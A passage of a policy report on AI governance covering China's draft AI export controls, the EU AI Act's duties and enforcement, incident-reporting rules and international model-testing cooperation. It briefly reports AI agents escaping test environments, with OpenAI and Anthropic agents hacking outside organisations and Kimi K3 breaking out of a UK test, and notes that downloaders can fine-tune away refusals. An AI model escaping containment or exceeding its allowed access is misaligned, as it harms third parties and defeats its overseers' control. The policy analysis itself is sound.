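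The proposal that followed on 16 October was milder. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by the commerce and science ministries, would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of restricted and prohibited exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that exporting a model's weights, source code or architecture would need a licence if the model meets any one of these tests:

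- training that took at least 10²⁶ operations
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten for certain capabilities

ChinaTalk reports that by 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have passed the first test, while four had passed the second, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The third test is the hardest to predict because the draft names no ranking body and counts usage, safety and training efficiency as well as performance. A fairly ordinary model might therefore qualify by ranking ninth on one of these measures. The parameter limit will also cover more models soon. Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

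Under a separate test, a model trained on what China calls "important data" could need a licence even if none of the data leaves the country, as the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The draft excludes some models for which such data made up no more than 0.1% of the total.

The draft would not control technology that is already public, so it would not affect K2-Think's base model. New open releases above the thresholds would get automatic licences, which the ministry told Xinhua would amount to clearance on filing. Like the American rules, the draft would allow open releases, but Chinese developers would have to file before publishing, while American developers can publish without asking permission. Because officials would receive every filing, they could later decide to stop approving them automatically.

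A temporary version of this system is already in force, and companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). So the government has not used the registration requirement to stop open releases in general. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who warned that new paperwork could still delay or prevent deals with foreign cloud companies. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministry had not yet published a final catalogue when Akin reviewed the draft on 20 November.

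Under the draft, foreigners could keep using even restricted Chinese models through apps and websites, and only a transfer of the underlying technology would count as an export. The American order of June did nearly the reverse, since it stopped people from using a hosted model while American law did not restrict open weights. ChinaTalk notes that the draft's threshold of 10²⁶ operations also appeared in a 2023 American executive order and in California's law on frontier models. The two rivals thus define a very large model in the same way without having negotiated it, although they attach different duties to the definition.

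Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues that America should respond to Chinese restrictions by spreading its own models as widely as possible. He wrote in July, before the draft exempted public weights, so he expected stricter restrictions than China proposed. He also argues that more users give a developer more data and feedback, but this applies poorly to open models, because people who run a downloaded model on their own machines don't have to send its developer anything. An open release can still win influence by getting foreign engineers used to a company's tools.

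### Training on a rival's answers

American companies complain that the developers of some Chinese open models took abilities from closed American models without permission through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often use distillation legitimately, for example when a company uses its own large model to teach a small one.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek had earlier told reviewers of its paper in *Nature* that it did not train its R1 reasoning model on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its web data would have included some AI-written text. That answer was about a different model from a different year, so it does not settle Anthropic's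 claim. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with the companies they accuse. Outsiders cannot easily check either side's claims, because the evidence is in the companies' own account records and training data.

Even if the accusations are true, it is unclear how much of the Chinese models' ability came from the answers of American models. A developer still needs a strong base model, chips and skilled engineers to use those answers. But an open release would spread whatever ability the developer did gain. If a Chinese company trained a model on Claude's answers and published the weights, an engineer in Brazil could build on them without knowing where the ability came from. Even if Anthropic closed the fraudulent accounts, it could not remove that ability from the downloaded copies.

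### Safety standards for a file that nobody can recall

Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 because the model ran on its own servers. If Alibaba deleted Qwen2.5, the copies on other people's machines would keep working, and so would K2-Think.

People who have the weights can also undo many safeguards. Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and someone with the weights can train it a little further until it stops refusing. A classifier that screens requests, like the one on Fable 5, is a separate program that a downloader can leave out. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. This shows that hackers find the model useful, but not how much worse it made their attacks.

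Some Chinese developers now try to leave the dangerous ability out. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This should last longer than training a model to refuse, because a downloader has to supply the missing knowledge instead of just unlocking it. The founder of a Chinese AI safety company told Ding and Anderson that removing such material from training is a good compromise but "not perfect". Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. China's draft, which would ban exports of some attack tools, may have influenced that decision, but Alibaba had also kept earlier flagship models closed for commercial reasons.

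Deciding who should be responsible for a modified model is harder still. Suppose an anonymous programmer changes K2-Think so that it no longer refuses requests, and a small company in Nairobi builds the result into a customer-service tool that gives a caller dangerous medical advice. Alibaba, whose model K2-Think is built on, could say that two other parties had changed it. MBZUAI could point to the programmer, whom nobody can find. The standard open licences also disclaim any warranty.

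One solution is to put the duty on whoever offers the service to the public, as China's rules on generative AI do. This seems fair, because the Kenyan company chose the model and profits from it, and a regulator can find the company. But a small company may not be able to test for dangers that only a large laboratory would recognise. The approach also does nothing about a criminal who runs the model at home. Duties on the original developer would cover more cases, but only if they applied before publication, when the developer can still decide not to release the model. European law is meant to divide duties between the developer and those who modify its model.

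One large advantage of open weights for common standards is that any government can test the models without asking permission. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, but it would not have needed Moonshot's permission to examine Kimi K3. According to Ding and Anderson, Kimi K3 broke out of the institute's test environment. Open weights also allowed the ETH Zurich researchers to check K2-Think.

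Institutes in Tokyo and London can also confirm that they tested the same file, and can repeat the test years later, whereas a company can change a hosted model between tests. Mutual recognition of test results should therefore be easier for open models, because a government that doubts a foreign result can rerun the test itself. China's draft export controls would help a little too. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that they offer automatic licences for technology exports connected with international standard-setting.

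Not every government has the hardware to run the largest models. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone of a model with two trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips. A small country might have to rent those chips abroad or rely on somebody else's results.

These tests also come after release, so they can help warn users but cannot stop a model from spreading. A result for one model does not carry over to its modified versions, which outnumbered official releases by more than nine to one on the leaderboard that Jin and colleagues studied. An institute that passed Qwen2.5 would have to test K2-Think separately, then decide which modified versions of K2-Think had enough users to justify testing.

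## European Union rules for models built abroad

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer in the world that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. A company in California or Singapore that does so may have few legal duties at home, but it must still document its model for EU officials, publish a summary of its training data and, if the model is among the most powerful, test it for serious risks. The European Commission gained the power to fine such companies on 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent questions to more than 30 of them but had announced no fines.

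### When a foreign model is on the EU market

Article 2 of the Act covers companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are located. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* defines this as first making the model available there, whether paid or free. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts internet access, downloads, cloud services and models inside apps as ways of placing a model on the market. It also counts some internal uses. An American bank that built its own general-purpose model and used it to decide on loans in Spain could therefore be covered without selling the model.

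A model can also reach the EU inside someone else's product. Suppose a developer in São Paulo sells a model only in Brazil, and a company in Lisbon builds it into tax software for Portuguese customers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the model is then on the EU market and the Brazilian developer has the legal duties. If the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the duties pass to the Lisbon company. A foreign developer can therefore avoid the Act by excluding EU use in its licence, but its European customers then take on duties they may be unable to meet, because they never saw the training data.

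The Act does not apply to models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a model goes on the market. American and European scientists can therefore train a model together without any of these duties until somebody offers it in the EU. American export law can require a licence much earlier, when one colleague shows controlled technology to another.

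### What a foreign developer has to do

The duties depend mainly on how much computing power the developer used in training.

| Model | Rough test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | More than 10²³ operations; generates language, images or video | Documentation for officials and for companies that build on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of training content; a representative in the EU if the developer is foreign |
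| General-purpose and open | The same, with published weights and a free licence | The copyright policy and the public summary |
| Systemic risk, open or closed | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | All the duties in the first row, plus risk assessment and reduction, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity |

A developer whose model crosses the upper threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than expected from its training, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also treat a model below the threshold the same way if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

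Alibaba's Qwen2.5 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it is a general-purpose model below the threshold for presumed systemic risk. Alibaba has until August 2027 to comply with the duties for such models because it released Qwen2.5 before they began on 2 August 2025. MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that turned Qwen2.5 into K2-Think, would count as the provider of a new model only if its own training used more than a third of the original amount, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. It almost certainly used much less. Even if it had used more, the Commission would expect MBZUAI to document only its changes. Most people who modify open models therefore have none of these duties, although a company that sells a product containing such a model may have other duties.

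The EU's upper threshold is one-tenth of the 10²⁶ operations in California's law and China's draft export rules. The largest Chinese training runs fall between the two thresholds, so developers who offer the strongest Chinese open models in the EU probably have the full set of EU duties.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order the developer to reduce a risk, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. The Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are private discussions with the developer, and to use these powers if the discussions are not enough.

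The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, about security, outside testing and how they monitor models in use, and a second set to more than 30 companies that had neither published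 training summaries nor joined the AI Office's informal dialogues. The news site Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests.

Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

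Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it excludes testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could reply that Article 55, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. The exclusion also ends once a model is on the market, so it offers less protection for tests of a released model. Nor does it cover "testing in real world conditions", though that phrase is hard to apply to an agent that escaped by accident. Bloomberg's sources suggested that officials might treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

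If the exclusion covers everything before release, a company could test a dangerous model carelessly in California and still comply with European law by fixing the problems before launch.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act's duties are general, so independent experts drafted a more detailed Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and those that refuse have to convince the Commission in some other way. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets fines.

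Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta was still absent, as were Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

In a LinkedIn post quoted in *Tech companies decide whether to sign EU's AI code of practice*, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the company refused to sign because the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. He may have a point about the detail, since a code that turns a phrase like "without undue delay" into a number of days adds to the requirement. But Meta must still comply with the Act, and having to prove compliance in its own way could leave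 it with more legal uncertainty than the signatories.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. TechInformed reported that xAI criticized the rest of the Code for "overreach", and Outlook Business reported that it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. xAI still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means.

Most leading American developers support the safety chapter, including one that disliked the rest of the Code. This is encouraging for common standards, because a safety test is more useful to another country than a European copyright policy.

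### Reporting the same incident to three governments

Incident reporting is a good test of whether different laws can work together, because the EU and two American states have adopted similar requirements. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. Both state laws apply mainly to large developers and could face federal challenges under the president's order on state AI laws.

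| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Usual deadline | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
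| Urgent cases | No shorter deadline than 2 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The 72-hour limit is already short |

The Act requires only a report "without undue delay", so the European numerical deadlines come from the Code. The Commission has also issued a standard reporting form, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

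The definitions of a reportable incident differ more than the deadlines. If an agent broke out of a test and copied files from a hospital in Lyon without hurting anyone, this would probably count under the Code as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days. It might not count under California's definition, which mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, but also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a risk much more likely. New York's law, after amendments, largely follows California's definition.

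One internal process could still satisfy all three. The company would record every event that meets any of the definitions and work to the shortest deadline, counted from when its staff first learn of the event. It would report an event to a government only if the event meets that government's definition. The extra cost should be small for a company that already investigates its own incidents.

The process would still produce up to three reports, because none of the three governments accepts a report made to another as a substitute. California's law allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but not with a European one. The companies can therefore harmonise their own practice without mutual recognition between governments. A regulator in Sacramento might never hear about the Lyon case, even though the same model is on sale in California.

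### Regulatory arbitrage and the Brussels effect

People who expect light regimes to pull standards down usually have *regulatory arbitrage* in mind, which means placing an activity in the country whose rules suit it best while still serving customers elsewhere. The argument has four premises:

1. Strict rules cost developers a significant amount.
2. A developer can avoid the cost by moving to a lighter regime without losing its customers.
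3. The saving is worth more than what it gives up by moving, such as staff and investors.
4. Governments that lose companies, or fear losing them, relax their rules.

The AI Act was designed to make the second premise false. If Mistral moved from Paris to San Francisco, it would have the same duties for every model it sold in France. The premise holds better for work before release, which the Act largely doesn't regulate, so a company can still choose where to run risky experiments. The third premise also looks weak for most companies, because they need researchers more than lighter paperwork, and researchers seem to choose a country mainly for its jobs and visas. The fourth could be true even if nobody moves, because a government may act simply because it fears that they will.

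The opposing argument is the *Brussels effect*, a term that the law professor Anu Bradford introduced in 2012 for the spread of EU rules through markets, without any treaty. It has five premises:

1. The EU market is too valuable for companies to leave.
2. The EU has the expertise and the will to enforce its rules.
3. Its rules are stricter than those of other large markets.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot move, such as European customers.
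5. Making separate versions costs more than following the strictest rule everywhere.

The first and fourth premises are fairly secure for the largest developers, since the EU has about 450 million people. The second is less secure. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The third is true of most duties but not all, since New York, for example, will require some incident reports sooner than the EU does.

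Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the duty. Developers train a large model once, at great cost, so protecting its weights from theft protects customers everywhere. Tests of whether the model can help someone make a weapon are also relevant in every country. These practices are therefore likely to spread beyond Europe. Other duties are much cheaper to meet for Europe alone, by switching off a feature for European users or sending a document only to the AI Office. American users may therefore get a better-tested model because of European law, but their government will not receive the documents sent to the AI Office.

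Even when companies follow European rules worldwide, the EU may not be the cause. American developers published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so it could be based partly on practices that some companies already followed. The clearest evidence of EU influence would be a company adopting worldwide a practice that it had previously refused and that only European law required.

### How a company might choose

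An invented example shows when the Brussels effect should work. A developer in a permissive country sells €800 million of AI services a year outside the EU and €200 million inside it. Complying with the AI Act costs €40 million a year in tests and paperwork. The compliant model also refuses more requests, so selling it outside the EU would lose the company €20 million in sales. Building and maintaining a separate EU version would cost €50 million. All other costs are the same in each case.

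| Choice | Calculation (€ million) | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| One compliant model worldwide | 800 + 200 − 40 − 20 | €940 million |
| A separate EU version | 800 + 200 − 40 − 50 | €910 million |
| Leave the EU | 800 | €800 million |

The company sells the compliant model everywhere. Both of the first two rows include the €40 million for tests and paperwork, so the choice between them depends only on whether a separate version costs more than the lost sales outside the EU. If engineers could make the European version with a filter costing €10 million, the second row would rise to €950 million, the company would split its product, and the Brussels effect would fail without any change in European law.

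The company would leave the EU only if complying cost more than its European sales are worth. For that to happen, the cost of tests and paperwork would have to rise from €40 million to more than €180 million. A company a tenth of the size would have €20 million of European sales, so it would do better to leave if its tests and paperwork still cost €40 million. The Act reduces this problem by reserving its most expensive duties for models that few small companies can afford to train.

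The company could also ignore the law. The maximum fine would be 3% of €1 billion, or €30 million, half of what it spends and loses by complying. Paying one fine would leave it with €970 million, more than any choice in the table. But if the Commission also took the model off the market, the company would have only €770 million. For a company like this one, the power to remove a model is a better deterrent than the fine, unless the Commission fines it repeatedly.

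Testing time can also change the decision. If the tests take three months, delaying the launch everywhere would cost a quarter of a year's sales, or €250 million, while delaying it only in the EU would cost €50 million. Even a company that intends to sell one compliant model worldwide may therefore launch it in the EU last.

### AI products that reached Europe late

Several well-known AI products arrived late in the EU. Google opened the Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. Apple held back Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones for about five months, from late 2024 to spring 2025, and blamed the delay on the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. European customers eventually received both products, as one would expect from the example, since both companies have large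 sales in the EU.

Meta came closer to leaving. The licence for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family, released in September 2024, gave no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that contained the models. Meta gave the weights away, so it lost little direct revenue by excluding Europe. If European sales in the example were almost nothing instead of €200 million, leaving would be the cheapest choice.

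None of these delays is good evidence about the AI Act, because they all happened before its duties for general-purpose models began. The companies mostly objected to European privacy or competition law. The EU's wait for Claude Mythos in June 2026 is not evidence either, because an American order blocked the EU's access. If the Act is delaying models, the effect should appear in launches since August 2025, but it would be hard to separate from those of privacy and competition law.

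### American pressure and the Omnibus

The US government has pressed the EU over its digital rules throughout this period. In August 2025 it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Later that month President Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies, and to restrict their access to American technology and chips. In November Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in European digital rules.

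Restricting chips to change how an ally regulates American companies would be an unusual use of export controls. The EU imports most of its advanced AI chips, so the threat gives the United States some influence over European safety rules, even though it has no comparable rules of its own.

In the same month as Lutnick's remarks, the Commission proposed softening the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The version that became law in July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

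There is better evidence for European causes of the delay than for American pressure, though the timing makes that plausible too. The European Commission says its 2025 consultations revealed problems in putting the Act into practice. The technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were also late, and the Commission's original proposal tied the delay to when the standards would be ready. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

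European interests could also explain the choice of which rules to delay. A German medical device manufacturer has at least as much reason to welcome more time as a laboratory in San Francisco. The rules that matter most to OpenAI and Anthropic are those on general-purpose models, and Lawfare notes that the delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers to enforce them. The Omnibus also made one part of the Act stricter by banning AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the rate for general-purpose models.

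Another amendment lets the Commission drop some requirements for high-risk AI systems where EU product law already gives equal or better protection. This removes duplicate requirements without weakening protection, as long as officials compare the two laws correctly.

So the Omnibus looks more like a correction made for European reasons than a concession to Washington. But the two explanations overlap, because European companies asked for relief partly by arguing that competitors elsewhere had lighter rules. The fourth premise of the arbitrage argument is that governments relax their rules for fear of losing business, and this can happen without any threat from an American president. If the EU postponed the rules again in late 2027, after the technical standards were ready, that would be much harder to explain as a correction.

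The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic will test American influence more directly. Both companies are American, the rules are already in force, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase tension with Washington. The Commission could have a sound legal reason to drop the cases, since the exclusion for testing may cover the escapes. Publishing that reasoning would help outsiders tell a legal judgement from a trade concession.

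## Joint tests and voluntary standards between governments

Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of government institutes that develops common methods for testing AI models. Some members have binding AI laws and others have almost none, but in July 2026 they agreed on their first joint guidance. It explains how to run one common kind of test, but not how to interpret the result. No member seems to have promised to keep a model off the market if it does badly in another member's test.

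Governments can make three kinds of commitments to each other about AI. They can agree to *talk*, by meeting regularly or warning each other about accidents. They can agree to *measure alike*, so that a score from Tokyo means the same thing in London. Or they can agree to *limit alike*, for example by holding back any model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test.

| Arrangement | Talk | Measure alike | Limit alike |
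|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Regular meetings since 2024 | Three joint exercises and one guidance document | No |
| Singapore's mappings to American and ISO standards | Contact between the agencies | Tables showing which checks overlap | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Its main purpose | Stated aims only | No |
| United States and China | Dialogue and incident channel | Exchange of testing practices expected | Nuclear and other military decisions only |

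### The network of AI institutes

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the institutes test models and have no power over developers, so a country can join without passing an AI law. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act.

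In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Dropping the word "safety" probably also made membership more comfortable for the United States, which had removed the word from its own institute's name six months earlier, when the institute became CAISI. CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for good measurement, according to its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026).

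The United States, which has few binding rules at home, supplied much of the text that other governments adopted for the common method, because the July guidance builds mainly on a draft that NIST had already published. This supports the argument that a permissive country can join a voluntary standard quickly. American developers also benefit, because foreign governments are more likely to test their models in a way the developers already know.

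### Testing the same models in ten languages

The first exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was small. Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a test of one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls this test a "proof-of-concept" for testing across borders.

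The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both people and another AI model graded the answers.

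The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the gap depended on the kind of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied by language, so it is hard to tell whether a low score in one country comes from the model or from the test.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts in both French and Telugu. The AI grader flags 90% of the unsafe answers in French but only 60% in Telugu, and never flags a safe answer. The French institute would report that 9% of answers were unsafe, and its partner testing in Telugu would report 6%. The model would look a third safer in Telugu, although it was equally unsafe in both languages. If people also graded a sample of the answers, the testers could estimate the share of unsafe answers the grader misses and correct the Telugu figure to 10% (6% divided by 0.6).

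Translation can cause similar problems. A prompt about forging an American tax form might mean little to a Kenyan, even in perfect Kiswahili, so the model's reply would be weak evidence of how it handles fraud in Kenya. The exercise led the institutes to recommend adapting prompts to local circumstances and giving human graders clearer instructions.

### Testing agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists the same nine participants as the second. Singapore led one part, on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).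 The participants were more interested in the testing methods than in ranking models.

Agents are harder to test consistently because testers have more choices to make, such as which tools to provide and how many times the agent may try. If an agent solves a hacking task in 10% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

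One institute could therefore correctly report a success rate of 10% and another 65% for the same agent on the same task. The 65% figure may be more useful to a bank worried about hackers, because an attacker can usually keep trying. The 10% figure is more useful to a company that wants to know how often an agent will do its job.

The United States helped lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise. It remained active in the network and hosted the San Diego meeting. Smaller groups also run their own tests. In January 2026 the South Korean and Singaporean institutes completed a test of whether agents leak confidential data during ordinary office work. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) reports that the agents sometimes did, even when nobody was trying to trick them.

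### The guidance of July 2026

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026 and published their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside testers who use existing tests graded by software.

Its most useful rule is that testers should always use the same scoring criteria and grader for every model but may vary the prompts, because a prompt that works badly with one model can hide what that model can do. To compare the most that two models can achieve, testers should look for the best prompt for each and record what they changed. Under the guidance, testers should also check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which would catch the error in the French and Telugu example.

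The guidance leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and how a model tends to behave, as well as studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. These are some of the most important subjects for safety. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic caused the escapes that European officials began investigating in 2026, and a supposed weakness in a safeguard led to the American order on two Claude models. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will focus particularly on agents next.

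It also leaves out how to interpret the results. The Japanese and French institutes could both follow it perfectly, find that a model answers 30% of questions about making a weapon, and still disagree about whether that is too many. The members probably couldn't have agreed otherwise, since a common danger level would put pressure on them to act on it.

### AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary framework

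Singapore encourages companies to test their own systems. AI Verify, the testing framework of its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), combines technical tests, such as whether a system treats different groups fairly, with questions about the company's procedures for managing it. The framework covers eleven principles and does not set a pass mark. According to NIST (2025), it is meant to help companies be more transparent and build trust through standardised tests.

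Singaporean companies sell much of their software abroad, where customers may ask about other standards. Two of the best known are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary set of practices, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Singapore has helped map AI Verify to both through "crosswalks", tables of corresponding requirements.

Govern 1.6, for example, is a NIST requirement that an organisation keep an inventory of its AI systems and give this work resources that match its risk priorities. Three crosswalks cover it.

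| Crosswalk | Requirement | Listed as corresponding to |
|---|---|---|
| NIST to ISO | Govern 1.6, inventory of AI systems | B.4.2 to B.4.6, documentation of data, tools, computing and staff |
| ISO to AI Verify | A.4, resources for AI systems | Organisational Considerations 12.1 |
| NIST to AI Verify | The whole of Govern 1 | 17 entries, including 12.1 |

Part B of the ISO standard explains how to carry out the controls in Part A, so B.4 and A.4 cover the same subject. A company in Singapore that keeps a register of its AI systems, with the data and staff behind each one, can use these tables to find which parts of the NIST and ISO documents the register addresses. It can then show the same register to an American customer who asks about NIST and a German customer who asks about ISO.

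But the tables show only that requirements are related, not equivalent. The direct crosswalk by NIST (2023) matches a group of seven practices with 17 entries in AI Verify and does not show which of those entries corresponds to the inventory requirement. Only the AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), read together with NIST's table for ISO, narrows the match to 12.1.

Even that match is loose, because the NIST requirement is about whether a company knows which AI systems it has, while the ISO entries cover the resources those systems use. A company that documented the data and computing for every system on its list would do well on the ISO entries, but it would do badly on the NIST requirement if it didn't know that its marketing department had bought a chatbot.

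The crosswalks also fall well short of mutual recognition, because the Singaporean and US systems are both voluntary and leave governments with little to recognise. Companies generally produce AI Verify results by testing themselves, and NIST's framework has no certificate. Accredited auditors do issue certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, but the crosswalks do not require anyone to accept them. The United States also has no mandatory federal test that it could waive for a company that had passed Singapore's. The crosswalks are still useful because they save companies some paperwork.

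The cooperation has at least lasted. NIST and IMDA published another crosswalk, for generative AI, in May 2025, four months after President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore also tries to bring American and Chinese scientists together. In April 2025 it hosted a conference of more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, which led to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The document divides safety research into assessing a system's risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems once they are in use.

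The participants were researchers and officials at a scientific meeting, so the Consensus does not bind any government. It sets out what scientists should study, but not what developers may release. Rivals can share this kind of work fairly easily because each side benefits if the other's systems are less likely to go out of control, and because American export law excludes ordinary published research. It is hard to tell how much of the research would have happened without the Consensus.

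### How Britain tests unreleased American models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many American models before public release, but only if the developers agree. AISI and the developers usually set out their cooperation in a memorandum of understanding, which states what both sides intend to do and normally cannot be enforced in court. AISI has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. In June 2026 South Korea became the fourth country to sign a security partnership with OpenAI. Bernama's *S. Korea Becomes 4th Country To Forge AI Security Alliance With OpenAI* (2026) reports that the two sides will exchange technical information and develop a safety assessment suited to the Korean language and society.

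Developers and governments both have reasons to agree to these tests. The developer gets free testing from specialists, some of whom know things about national security that it does not, and the government learns what upcoming models can do before criminals find out.

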